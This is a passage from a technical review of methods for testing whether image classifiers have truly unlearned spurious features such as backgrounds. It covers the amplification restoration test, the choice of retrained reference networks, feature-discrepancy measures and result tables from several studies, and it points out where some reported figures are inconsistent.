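| Feature, within each class | 16.5 / 35.5 | 32.2 / 17.6 | 28.3 / 25.2 |
| Feature, across all classes | 11.5 / 20.0 | 20.5 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 11.5 |
| Label | 18.0 / 2.5 | 24.0 / 1.5 | 28.0 / −1.0 |

On Waterbirds, moving along the label direction lowers worst-group accuracy slightly more than ART does, but increases shortcut errors by only 2.5 points. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the shortcut has returned.

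Even the small rise needs careful interpretation, because the pooled rate gives little weight to waterbirds on land. An 18-point loss confined to that group would raise the pooled rate by only 4 points.

### The correction for the label direction

The result depends heavily on *ρ*. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy drops by an average of 38.7 points with no correction for the label direction, 32.2 with the default of one half, and 1.9 with full correction.

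Lu and Ji include the correction because the estimate of *u*<sub>c</sub> can include part of the core feature. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and if the held-out ones look less like typical waterbirds, *u*<sub>c</sub> will partly encode shape. Suppose the estimate is (0.95, 0.31) instead of (1, 0), and the head's score difference is 2 · shape, which doesn't depend on the background. ART then moves a waterbird on land by about 3.6 against *u*<sub>c</sub>, which lowers its shape entry from 1 to about −0.1. The head then classifies the bird as a landbird, so a classifier that doesn't use the shortcut fails the test.

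*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar error in research on language models, which it calls an interpretability illusion. A direction can combine two parts of the representation. One varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and the other, which is dormant, affects the output but hardly varies with the feature. Moving along the direction activates the dormant part. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), changing the activation along one such direction reduced the output measure by 46.7%, but replacing the whole layer's activation did not reduce it at all, so the network does not itself produce the measured effect.

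On Waterbirds, pasting the same bird onto another background would show how *h* changes when only the background changes. If a step of the same size along *u*<sub>c</sub> changes the scores much more than this swap does, the direction probably encodes something besides the background.

The correction can cause the opposite error. Because most waterbirds in the biased training set are on water, the label direction includes the background. In the two-entry example, the class averages are (0.9, 1) and (−0.9, −1), so removing the label direction also removes part of the background and tilts *u*<sub>c</sub> towards "less like a waterbird". The table shows how much a step of 1 along *u*<sub>c</sub> adds to the waterbird score relative to the landbird score. A positive number means ART will push conflicting images towards the wrong class.

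| Head's weights | No correction | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2) | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | −0.13 | −0.97 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −0.61 | −1.34 |

The head with weights (1.8, 2) relies on the background almost as much as on the bird, yet the fully corrected test does not detect this. The neural collapse that Gao and colleagues describe can bring real heads close to this case. If a head's weights line up perfectly with the class averages, measured from the overall average, no movement at right angles to the label direction can affect a two-class prediction. The 1.9-point drop on CelebA is therefore poor evidence that those classifiers are free of the shortcut.

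With the default correction, the head that ignores the background makes fewer errors on conflicting images after amplification. This may be why amplification lowered the shortcut error rate of the balanced-retraining network on Waterbirds. An unlinked classifier therefore need not score exactly zero on this test, and the test can miss a moderate link such as the one in the middle row.

Setting *ρ* to one half is therefore a compromise between two errors, and the method gives no reason to treat that value as correct. Results for several values of *ρ* would show whether the ranking of methods depends on this choice. Another option is to give all groups equal weight when computing the class averages. In the example, this would remove the background from the label direction, so full correction would remove only the unwanted shape component.

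### Amplification strength and true labels

The drop also grows with *β*. On CelebA, it averages 4.2 points at *β* = 0.25 and 32.2 at *β* = 2. Lu and Ji chose the higher value as a stress test that makes differences between methods easy to measure. But that value can move images well outside the range of real ones. In the example, the background entry reached −4.8, although real images had only 1 or −1. A large drop at *β* = 2 shows that the head still responds to the direction, but it doesn't show how often real images would trigger the error. Capping the movement at the strongest value found in real images would give a better idea of how often that happens.

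ART also uses each test image's true label, which a deployed classifier would not have, to choose the direction and class average. When Lu and Ji used the predicted label instead, the average rise in shortcut errors shrank from 35.5 to 23.0 points on Waterbirds, from 17.6 to 12.0 on CelebA and from 25.2 to 14.5 on SpuCoDogs. Most of the effect does not depend on the true label. A correctly classified image gets the same treatment either way, so the difference must come from images that the network had already misclassified.

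### Combining the test with a probe

Lu and Ji read ART together with the probe that predicts the feature within each class. They treat probe accuracy above 70% as clearly readable and a drop in worst-group accuracy of more than 15 points as substantial, which gives four outcomes:

| | Small drop after amplification | Large drop after amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Low probe accuracy | deleted from the representation | missed by the probe |
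| High probe accuracy | decoupled from the head | restorable |

They offer this as a guide rather than a strict rule. Most of the methods they tested had high probe accuracy, so the main distinction was whether a method was decoupled or restorable. The adapted forgetting algorithms were often restorable, while GroupDRO and DFR came closer to being decoupled in several settings.

Worst-group accuracy is a poor basis for that distinction when it starts low. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy falls only from 11.8% to 4.5%, so it would qualify as decoupled under the thresholds, although it is the biased starting model and its shortcut error rate rises by 35.9 points. A network that starts below 15% cannot lose 15 points, so the rise in shortcut errors should count as well.

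For DFR on Waterbirds, the two measures contradict each other. Worst-group accuracy falls by 9.2 points to 72.1%, so the shortcut error rate can be at most 27.9%, but the reported rate after amplification is 55.4%. It is therefore unclear whether DFR leaves a restorable link on Waterbirds. For A-NegGrad+, the reported rates stay within the limit set by worst-group accuracy on all three data sets.

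### Retraining the head against the test

Lu and Ji also applied ART to their repaired A-NegGrad+ networks, whose new heads they had trained on both original and amplified representations. On SpuCoDogs, amplification raised the shortcut error rate from 20.6% to 24.8% with the new head, compared with 26.8% to 61.2% with the old one. With the new heads, it lowered the rate from 28.5% to 23.3% on Waterbirds and from 12.3% to 6.1% on CelebA.

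On CelebA, the repair cut worst-group accuracy on real inputs from 81.8% to 50.6%. Worst-group accuracy was higher, at 71.1%, on artificially amplified representations, probably because the new head had adapted to the amplification itself.

A head that ignored *u*<sub>c</sub> would make the same predictions before and after amplification, but shortcut errors fell on two data sets. This suggests that movement along *u*<sub>c</sub> now has the opposite effect, rather than no effect, as Lu and Ji's term "decoupling" implies. Either the new head treats the feature as evidence against its usual class, or the correction for the label direction has tilted *u*<sub>c</sub>, as in the example. Passing ART is also weak evidence that the association is gone when the head was trained on ART's own directions.

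### Recovering a deleted class

Studies of class unlearning have tried to recover a whole forgotten class rather than an association. Their methods differ in how much outside information they add.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, averaged the representations of five images of the deleted class to get a prototype. They scaled it to length 1 and mixed it into the head in place of the deleted class's weights. They chose the mixture so that accuracy on the other classes fell by at most one percentage point.

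Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, used random vectors instead of images. They passed the vectors to the edited network's head and kept those it classified with the most and the least confidence. They gave the confident vectors their predicted labels and the uncertain ones the deleted class's label, then briefly retrained the head on both. The retraining adds roughly the average of the uncertain vectors to the deleted class's weights, which helps if that average points in a similar direction to the average of the real images.

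Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, left all the weights alone and steered the representation. They used a sparse autoencoder to find components specific to the deleted class in a middle layer, then changed their values in the edited network to

*ĥ*<sub>j</sub> = *h*<sub>edited, j</sub> + *α* (*h*<sub>original, j</sub> − *h*<sub>edited, j</sub>)

With *α* = 1, this would copy the original network's value. They used *α* = 10, which goes far past that value. ART instead amplifies what is already in the edited network's representation, without taking any values from the original network.

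The table shows accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class after each kind of recovery. The experiments used different networks and images, so comparisons are safest within a column.

| Network | Five images (Ha and colleagues) | Random vectors (Dehghani and colleagues) | Steering in layer 9 (Jang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 58.7% | 32.7% | 99.6% |
| Random labels | 64.1% | 71.6% | 100% |
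| SalUn | 95.3% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| SCRUB | not tested | 33.2% | 100% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 95.2% | not tested |

All three methods partly recover the class even from a network retrained without it. In Jang's experiment, the retrained network started from weights pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, and the researchers conclude that the relevant features came from those weights. The inserted values may also have produced part of the effect. As with a probe, high recovery therefore doesn't prove that an unlearned network retained information about the class, so Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained network's recovery score from the unlearned network's. After this subtraction, SalUn and DELETE clearly left extra structure behind, but SCRUB left little on CIFAR-10.

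Low recovery is also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues recovered 0% from EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, and they count this as deletion. But the retrained layers may encode classes differently, in which case values from the original network would be largely incompatible with them, regardless of what information the earlier layers still held.

### How a classifier can pass with the link intact

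ART reports no change for a class if the gate rejects its direction, which can happen just because there are too few images. For example, holding out a third of the 56 waterbirds on land would give fewer than the required 20 images, so the test would leave every waterbird unchanged, however strongly the head depended on water. A result of no change is therefore informative only alongside a record of which gates were open.

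Like the nearest-centre test, ART relies on the difference between two averages, so it can also miss a feature that has no single direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describe the same weakness in methods that erase a feature linearly. Lu and Ji acknowledge that nonlinear interventions might restore a link that ART does not, and that their version examines only the last representation before the head.

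The class-unlearning studies show that recovery of a deleted class can depend heavily on the method used. Ha and colleagues first fine-tuned edited networks for one pass on a few images of the deleted class, which mostly failed, and then succeeded with prototypes. Their defence, Spotter, scatters the representations of the deleted class. It cut recovery on CIFAR-10 to 0.24%, compared with 58.7% for the retrained network. When they combined Spotter with SalUn, a small cluster of the deleted class remained. Five randomly chosen images were unlikely to reveal this cluster, but a prototype computed from it might have recovered part of the class.

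Dehghani and colleagues used DELETE to remove five CIFAR-100 classes from one network. Their random vectors recovered 0% accuracy on those classes, but prototypes from five real images per class recovered 39.0%.

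## What should the edited classifier be compared with?

The recovery tests and the forgetting gap count only what an edited network has beyond a retrained one, so a badly chosen reference can give a misleading result even if the test itself works. The choice is simple for a deleted class, because researchers can train a new network without that class, but for a spurious feature they could use several different training sets, which lead to different networks.

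### Why retraining is the usual reference

A network trained from scratch on the retain set cannot have been influenced by the forget set. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the images vary, so the formal definition compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it as follows. For every set *R* of possible weights,

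Pr[edited weights in *R*] ≤ e<sup>*κ*</sup> · Pr[retrained weights in *R*] + *τ*

and the same must hold with "edited" and "retrained" swapped. The tolerances *κ* and *τ* are small. With *κ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Under this definition, the classifier may still label the forgotten images correctly. A network retrained without some of the waterbirds may still recognise them, because it learned from similar birds. Unlearning only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from training on those particular images.

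Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples. The reference is then a network retrained without any example of that behaviour, including examples that nobody has identified. They concede that specifying this full set may be impossible in practice.

A spurious link fits neither definition well, because it lies in the proportions of the four groups rather than in particular images, and many different deletions would break it.

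### Three ways to retrain on Waterbirds

One could leave out every image with water, keep every bird but erase its background, or balance the groups. The table uses the training counts for Waterbirds.

| Training set for the reference | Images | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images with water | 3,554 | 3,498 | 56 | land only |
| Backgrounds erased | 4,795 | 3,682 | 1,113 | plain grey |
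| Equal numbers on land and water | 480 | 368 | 112 | land and water |

In all three sets, the background gives no information about the bird. But in the set without water images, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 in the other two. A network trained on that set would probably predict "waterbird" too rarely on any background. An edited classifier that matched this network would have lost some of its ability to recognize waterbirds.

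Erasing the backgrounds keeps every bird in the training set, but the network is then trained on images without scenery. This is why the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on grey backgrounds did poorly on ordinary Waterbirds images, even though it had learned no link between background and class. Pasting each bird onto a randomly chosen background would avoid this problem, but there is no comparable way to remove gender from a CelebA portrait.

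Balancing keeps real backgrounds but discards nine-tenths of the images. The groups can differ in size as long as the same proportion of each kind of bird appears on water. Keeping only three of the waterbirds on water achieves this and leaves 3,741 images, with about 95% of each kind of bird on land, but only 59 of the images show waterbirds. Keeping only ten of the landbirds on land instead leaves 1,307 images, with about 95% of each kind on water, but only 194 show landbirds.

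Another option is to keep all the images and draw from the four groups equally often. Each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land then comes up about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, which makes it easy for the network to memorise those 56. Lu and Ji do not say how they balanced their groups.

Their balanced network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 50.3%, far below DFR's, but amplifying the background signal lowered it by only 3.0 points. The network is therefore a reasonable reference for how little the background should matter, but a poor one for how well a classifier can recognise the birds. A measure that rewarded similarity to this network in every respect would penalise DFR for recognising more birds. For accuracy, it makes more sense to compare an edited classifier with the best debiased network.

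The starting weights are also part of the reference. Lu and Ji began balanced retraining from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which is sensible with so few birds but means that training has two stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of such stages can matter. If two linear models are trained on the same two data sets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, their predictions diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can match a given retrained model.

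In experiments on language models, the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 points with the order of training. The experiments did not include image classifiers, and the results cover only unlearning methods that use the forget set alone, which excludes NegGrad+ and SCRUB. They are still a reason to train the reference network in the same stages, and in the same order, as the classifier under test.

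### How much do retrained networks differ?

Two networks retrained on the same data are not identical. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026, *Erased, but Not Gone*) measured this variation by retraining ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one class deleted. On images of the deleted class, the similarity (CKA) between pairs of these networks mostly lay between 0.777 and 0.836. An eleventh retrained network, held out as a control, had an average similarity of 0.800 to the ten.

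We could therefore expect an ideal method to reach a similarity of about 0.8, not 1. The original network's similarity to the retrained ones was 0.580. SSD raised it to 0.603, about a tenth of the way to 0.8, while SCRUB lowered it to 0.517. Both methods cut accuracy on the deleted class to zero.

Yong and colleagues also compared how SCRUB and retraining shifted the average *h*. For the deleted class, the two shifts had a cosine of 0.925, close to the control's 0.956, so SCRUB moved that class in roughly the right direction. For the remaining classes, the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the control, which means SCRUB moved them in the wrong direction.

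To decide whether such differences exceed chance, they resampled the ten retrained networks 10,000 times and counted an edited network as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the resulting range at least 95% of the time. Six of the seven unlearning methods failed on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, which edits representations, failed on four and was inconclusive on two. The control passed five and was inconclusive on one. A network that passes has not necessarily forgotten the class, and the researchers present retraining as a diagnostic aid rather than a requirement for every use of unlearning.

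They then fine-tuned each network on five images of the deleted class, aiming for 90% accuracy on that class's test images. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes, with 36% to 58% accuracy on the other classes. SSD networks reached it in 25 to 35 passes and kept 79% to 83% accuracy on the other classes. Networks edited by Amnesiac Unlearning never reached it, although their similarity to the retrained networks was 0.087. Similarity to the retrained networks is thus a poor guide to how easily a class can be recovered.

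The same precaution applies to spurious features. In Lu and Ji, the balanced Waterbirds networks had a mean shortcut error rate of 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over five runs. An edited network with a rate of 14% or 20% would be hard to distinguish from those networks.

### When retraining learns a new feature

Retraining a network can add features as well as remove them. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct a case in which the retrained network has a feature that the original never had.

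Each example in their model has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1, and three inputs. One is the shortcut, *s* = *c* · *y*, which always determines the label. The other two are random signs, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, multiplied by a scale factor. Neither sign alone carries information about the label, but their product does. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR because the label depends on whether the two signs differ.

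| | Share of examples | Shortcut | *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − *ε* | *cy* | *y* | √*ε* |
| Forget set | *ε* | *cy* | −*y* | √(1 − *ε*) |

Suppose *ε* = 0.05. In 95% of the examples, the product of the two scaled inputs has size 0.05 and points to the right label. In the other 5%, it has size 0.95 and points to the wrong one. The influences of the two groups cancel exactly, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Once the 5% are removed, the product predicts every remaining label.

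The network computes

*f* = *as* + ½(*u* · *z̃*)² − ½(*v* · *z̃*)²

where *z̃* is the scaled pair of signs, and *a*, *u* and *v* are learned. The difference of squares lets it represent the product, since (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² − (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)² = 4*z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>. Dolgova and colleagues define a feature's strength as the variance of the representation along its direction. With all the data, the strength of the XOR feature stays at zero. With the forget set deleted, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature tends to zero as training continues.

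Retraining drops the shortcut only in the sense that the XOR feature eventually grows much faster than the weight *a*, which also keeps growing. The switch can take extremely long. With *ε* = 0.05, *c* = 1 and starting weights of size 1, the paper's formulas imply that the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut only when the score in favour of the correct label reaches about 69. The error on each training example is then around 10<sup>−30</sup>, far below what a real training run would reach. With a weaker shortcut, *c* = 0.2, the switch comes early, at a score of about 0.6.

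The deleted examples have the same shortcut as all the others, but their core feature is strong and misleading, as if a twentieth of the birds had very clear shapes of the wrong kind. The theorem shows that a small group of images can determine which feature a network learns, even if their backgrounds are ordinary. It therefore does not describe the effect of deleting Waterbirds images because of their backgrounds.

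### Why forgetting algorithms miss the new feature

Dolgova and colleagues also prove what happens when forgetting algorithms start from the network trained on all the data. Under random labelling, which here gives each forgotten example either label with equal chance, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature tends to

(1 − *ε*) / (2*ε*)

The ratio is 9.5 for *ε* = 0.05 and 49.5 for *ε* = 0.01, whereas retraining brings it to zero. Random labels push the scores of the forgotten examples towards zero by shrinking the shortcut and growing the XOR feature until the two cancel on those examples, so the shortcut remains in the network. Further training on the retain set leads to the same ratio.

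Gradient ascent reaches the retrained network's ratio, but it can take almost as long as retraining. For long training runs with *ε* = 0.05 and *c* = 1, the paper's formula puts this time at about 31% of the retraining time if the starting weights have size 1, and about 90% if they have size 0.1. This percentage approaches 100% as the starting weights shrink or the shortcut gets stronger. Both changes also delay the point at which retraining switches features.

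When the algorithm stops also matters, because gradient ascent steadily lowers *a* and nothing in the paper's equations keeps it from falling below zero. If the algorithm continues after the ratios match, *a* eventually turns negative and the shortcut counts against the label it used to support.

### Equal predictions, different features

An edited network can give the same outputs as the reference on every image and still have different internal representations. Suppose the reference is a retrained network that represents only a bird's shape, as 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and its head has a weight of 2. The edited network also represents water, as a second entry equal to 1 when water is present. Its head has weights (2, 0), so the water entry has no effect and both networks give the same scores.

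Training both heads for one step on a waterbird on water raises each weight by 0.1 times the corresponding entry. The retrained network's weight becomes 2.1 and the edited network's weights become (2.1, 0.1). A landbird on water now scores −2.1 in the retrained network and −2.0 in the edited one, because water now moves the edited network's score towards "waterbird".

Dolgova and colleagues prove the general result. Let *K*<sub>ij</sub> be the dot product of the representations of images *i* and *j*. If two networks initially give the same scores for all the images, then

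Σ<sub>i</sub> *D*<sub>i</sub>² / (*η*² ‖*g*<sub>i</sub>‖²) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (*K*<sub>ij</sub><sup>retrained</sup> − *K*<sub>ij</sub><sup>edited</sup>)²

where *D*<sub>i</sub>² is the total squared difference between their scores after one update of the heads on image *i*, *η* is the step size, and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the error with respect to the scores. In the example, the dot product of a waterbird on water and a landbird on water is −1 in the retrained network and 0 in the edited one.

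The difference after one update is proportional to *η*, so a single small step may not change any predicted class.

### Measuring which features are missing

To compare real networks, Dolgova and colleagues define a "feature" without relying on names such as water or shape. They train 20 networks with different random seeds and find the main directions of variation in each one's representation. Directions from different networks belong to the same feature if they respond similarly to the same images. Each feature *t* has a strength *w*<sub>t</sub>, the average variance along its directions.

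For each feature of the retrained networks, they find the highest correlation *ρ*<sub>t</sub> with any main direction in the edited networks. The penalty for a poor match is

*d*<sub>t</sub> = √(1 − min(1, *ρ*<sub>t</sub>/*γ*)²)

where *γ* is the correlation that counts as a full match. The feature discrepancy combines these penalties:

*D* = √(Σ *w*<sub>t</sub>² *d*<sub>t</sub>²) / √(Σ *w*<sub>t</sub>²)

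If the retrained networks have two features, with strengths 3 and 1, *D* is 0.32 when the edited networks lack only the weaker feature and 0.95 when they lack only the stronger one. Swapping the two sets of networks measures the opposite fault, where the edited networks have features that the retrained ones lack. A two-sided version of *D* combines both measurements.

A feature counts as matched if it has a match in at least one of the 20 edited networks, and the measure does not account for the strength of a matched feature. An edit that made the water feature a hundred times weaker could therefore get the same result as one that left it unchanged, provided water remained among the main directions.

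### What the missing features cost

The main experiment used the CIFAR-100 data set and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers deleted one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories, a fifth of the training images, and applied eight unlearning methods. They then froze each representation and trained a new head to recognise flowers in another data set, Flowers-102. The discrepancy in the table counts features of the retrained networks that are missing on the flower images.

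| Network | Accuracy on deleted classes | Feature discrepancy | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Influence unlearning | 100% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
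| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Networks with more missing features generally did worse on flowers, though NegGrad+ was the clearest exception. But influence unlearning, a one-off correction to the weights, came closest to the retrained network's score on flowers even though it hadn't forgotten anything. The original network, with a discrepancy of 0.049, also reached 89.71%. Testing transfer to a new task therefore reveals damage to useful features, but a good score is not evidence that the edit removed anything.

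Partial relearning tests more directly for information the edit left behind. The researchers trained a new head on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured its accuracy on the whole forget set. The original network and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster. Among the other methods, those with a larger two-sided discrepancy on the forget set had accuracies further from that of retraining, some higher and some lower. Representation Unlearning had the accuracies closest to retraining immediately after the edit, but the largest discrepancy on the forget set and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

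To test whether the mismatch causes these gaps, the researchers added the missing features to SalUn's representation by copying the paired retrained network's responses to the same images. This closed most of the gap on Flowers-102 and on a set of pet photographs, while adding random directions did not. In partial relearning, also removing the features that the retrained network lacked brought the result closer to that network's.

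The random control is weak because its responses are combinations of entries already in the edited network's representation, so they give a linear head no new information. The copied responses come from the retrained network, so adding randomly chosen features from that network would be a fairer control. Because the intervention requires a retrained network, it can help diagnose a failed edit but cannot replace retraining.

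Most of these experiments delete whole classes, so they apply to spurious features only by analogy. In one that comes closer, Dolgova and colleagues used a ResNet-56 and CIFAR-100. They deleted images of fish and aquatic mammals with blue borders and images of trees and flowers with green borders, which together made up 4.64% of the training images. The edited networks again differed from the retrained ones in their features, and correcting SalUn's features again brought its network closer to the retrained one.

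A network retrained without those images is still a doubtful reference for judging whether the colour has been unlearned. Under this rule, none of the remaining fish have blue borders, but images of other classes may, so the retrained network could learn to treat blue as evidence against "fish". Comparing accuracy on fish with and without blue borders would show whether this happened, but the published results do not include that comparison.

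## How do the methods compare under the same tests?

Lu and Ji applied the same tests to nine ways of producing a classifier, including balanced retraining, with the same kind of network and five runs each. Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by the shortcut error rate, both in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the changes, in percentage points, when the restoration test amplifies the spurious feature.

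| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 (−7.3) / 53.2 (+35.9) | 36.7 (−22.8) / 13.6 (+17.2) | 33.4 (−31.4) / 65.7 (+32.0) |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 (−3.0) / 17.3 (−7.0) | 80.6 (−2.7) / 15.3 (+9.8)* | 77.4 (−2.2) / 13.2 (−10.0) |
| GroupDRO | 64.0 (−8.7) / 26.0 (+17.6) | 82.6 (−23.7) / 16.6 (+12.3) | 85.6 (−10.8) / 12.3 (−4.3) |
| DFR | 81.3 (−9.2) / 17.2 (+38.2)* | 81.7 (−24.5) / 15.3 (+15.6) | 86.0 (−11.4) / 13.2 (+15.6)* |
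| JTT | 30.3 (−7.1) / 47.8 (+18.0) | 78.5 (−26.8) / 10.8 (+18.4) | 83.0 (−11.4) / 31.7 (+11.3)* |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 (−28.2) / 49.6 (+37.0) | 81.8 (−35.7) / 17.4 (+19.0) | 70.6 (−36.2) / 26.8 (+34.4) |
| A-SCRUB | 28.3 (−19.9) / 48.2 (+38.4) | 57.2 (−32.8) / 13.7 (+19.8) | 55.8 (−45.8) / 44.2 (+44.4) |
| A-SalUn | 20.6 (−12.8) / 34.3 (+39.4) | 82.8 (−28.9) / 16.7 (+17.7) | 68.0 (−44.4) / 29.6 (+40.3) |
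| A-SSD | 36.8 (−20.1) / 32.8 (+42.6) | 81.1 (−47.8) / 18.3 (+21.4) | 64.6 (−21.0) / 31.8 (+20.5) |

An asterisk marks the four cells where worst-group accuracy and the shortcut error rate total more than 100%, before or after amplification, which is impossible with two classes.

On ordinary CelebA test images, six of the nine methods have similar worst-group accuracy, between 80.6% and 82.8%. After amplification, the same six range from 77.9% for balanced retraining to 33.3% for A-SSD, which is lower than the ordinary network's score on unaltered images.

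The worst group is probably blond men, who are rare. The official CelebA test split has 19,962 images, according to *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026). If Lu and Ji used it and blond men are as rare there as in the training set, the group has about 170 images, and a score of 81% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The differences between the six methods before amplification may therefore be due to chance, but A-SSD's loss of 47.8 points is far too large for that. Its shortcut error rate also rose, from 18.3% to 39.7%. Most conflicting images in CelebA show non-blond women, so the network now labels about two in five non-blond women as blond.

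Every adapted forgetting algorithm lost more worst-group accuracy than GroupDRO, DFR and JTT did on the same data set. On Waterbirds, the adapted algorithms started far below DFR and GroupDRO, so a high starting score does not explain their larger losses. The difference may come from the training objectives. The three debiasing methods give extra weight to images that are rare or that the classifier gets wrong, which favors a head that uses the bird. The adapted algorithms are meant to make the background hard to predict from the representation, but probes could still predict it about as easily as before.

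The results do not show which adapted algorithm is best. A-NegGrad+ lost the most on Waterbirds, A-SSD on CelebA and A-SCRUB on SpuCoDogs. Even before amplification, their ranking depends on the measure. On Waterbirds, A-NegGrad+ has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four but also the highest shortcut error rate. A-SalUn has the lowest worst-group accuracy and the second-lowest shortcut error rate, so it probably helped landbirds on water much more than waterbirds on land.

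### Have GroupDRO and DFR broken the link?

Lu and Ji are generous in placing GroupDRO and DFR closer to decoupling, because their 15-point threshold applies only to the loss of worst-group accuracy. Excluding ordinary training and balanced retraining, seven of the 21 combinations of method and data set lose less than 15 points. One of the seven is A-SalUn on Waterbirds, even though its shortcut error rate rose by 39.4 points. None of the seven is on CelebA, where GroupDRO and DFR lost slightly more worst-group accuracy than the ordinary network.

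Applying the same 15-point limit to the rise in shortcut errors leaves only GroupDRO and JTT on SpuCoDogs, and JTT's figures there contradict each other. Balanced retraining stays within both limits on all three data sets, although its two figures for CelebA after amplification add up to 103%.

The result for DFR on Waterbirds is the most doubtful. Its shortcut error rate reportedly rose by 38.2 points, almost as much as A-SCRUB's, although Lu and Ji class A-SCRUB among the methods that often leave a restorable link. A rise that large would mean DFR lost at least 36.7 points of worst-group accuracy, the largest loss on Waterbirds, but the published loss is 9.2 points, which would limit the rise to at most 10.7 points.

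DFR also did poorly in the experiment with date stamps on skin lesions. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points under amplification, the largest drop of any method. A-SSD lost 17.9 points, and balanced retraining stayed largely stable. The main effect for GroupDRO and A-NegGrad+ was that the classifier labelled more stamped images of other lesions as melanoma. A-SCRUB and A-SalUn showed smaller increases in this error.

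Lu and Ji do not report the starting accuracies or error rates for this experiment. Each group combines a lesion type with the presence or absence of a stamp, so the worst group could consist of a rare lesion type that the classifier confuses with something other than melanoma. DFR's drop in worst-group accuracy therefore shows that its head is fragile, but not necessarily that the link between stamps and melanoma returned.

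### Fictitious Class Removal and its rivals

Lu and Ji did not test Fictitious Class Removal, the method that edits a single weight, but Hakemi and colleagues compared it with other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Each cell in the next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, followed by the gap to average accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
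|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.4 / 2.1 | 88.9 / 4.0 | 66.0 / 7.6 |
| PDE | training and validation | 90.3 / 2.1 | 91.0 / 1.0 | – |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 / 6.6 | 88.0 / 6.9 | 64.6 / 9.8 |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 / 1.3 | 88.3 / 3.0 | 72.8 / 4.7 |
| LBC | validation | 88.1 / 6.0 | 87.4 / 5.0 | – |
| DaC | validation | 92.3 / 3.0 | 81.9 / 9.5 | 78.3 / 1.0 |
| Ordinary training | none | 75.3 / 24.4 | 48.8 / 47.1 | 62.1 / 10.8 |
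| MaskTune | none | 86.4 / 6.6 | 78.0 / 13.3 | 66.3 / 6.8 |
| LC | none | 90.5 / – | 88.1 / – | – |
| DISC | none | 88.7 / 5.1 | – | 73.5 / 2.0 |
| DFR with ExMap | none | 92.5 / 3.5 | 84.4 / 7.4 | – |
| Fictitious Class Removal | none, as listed | 93.2 / 1.9 | 84.9 / 5.4 | 78.3 / 0.1 |

The competing methods not yet described are also debiasing methods. For example, PDE trains on a progressively larger data set, LC corrects the class scores, and ExMap uses heatmaps to infer the groups that DFR needs. DISC is the method from *Discover and Cure*.

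Fictitious Class Removal has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and ties with DaC on MetaShift. It leads DFR on Waterbirds by 0.3 points, which is two images if the worst group is the 642 waterbirds on land. PDE, GroupDRO and DFR all have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Fictitious Class Removal needs group labels to choose its neutralisation rate.

The gap for ordinary training on Waterbirds is hard to believe. A worst-group accuracy of 75.3% and a gap of 24.4 points imply an average of 99.7%. Even with the groups weighted as in training, the network could reach that average only by correctly classifying every image outside its worst group, including every landbird on water. The improvement from 24.4 to 1.9 points is therefore unreliable. On CelebA, the figures imply that the edit lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 90.3%.

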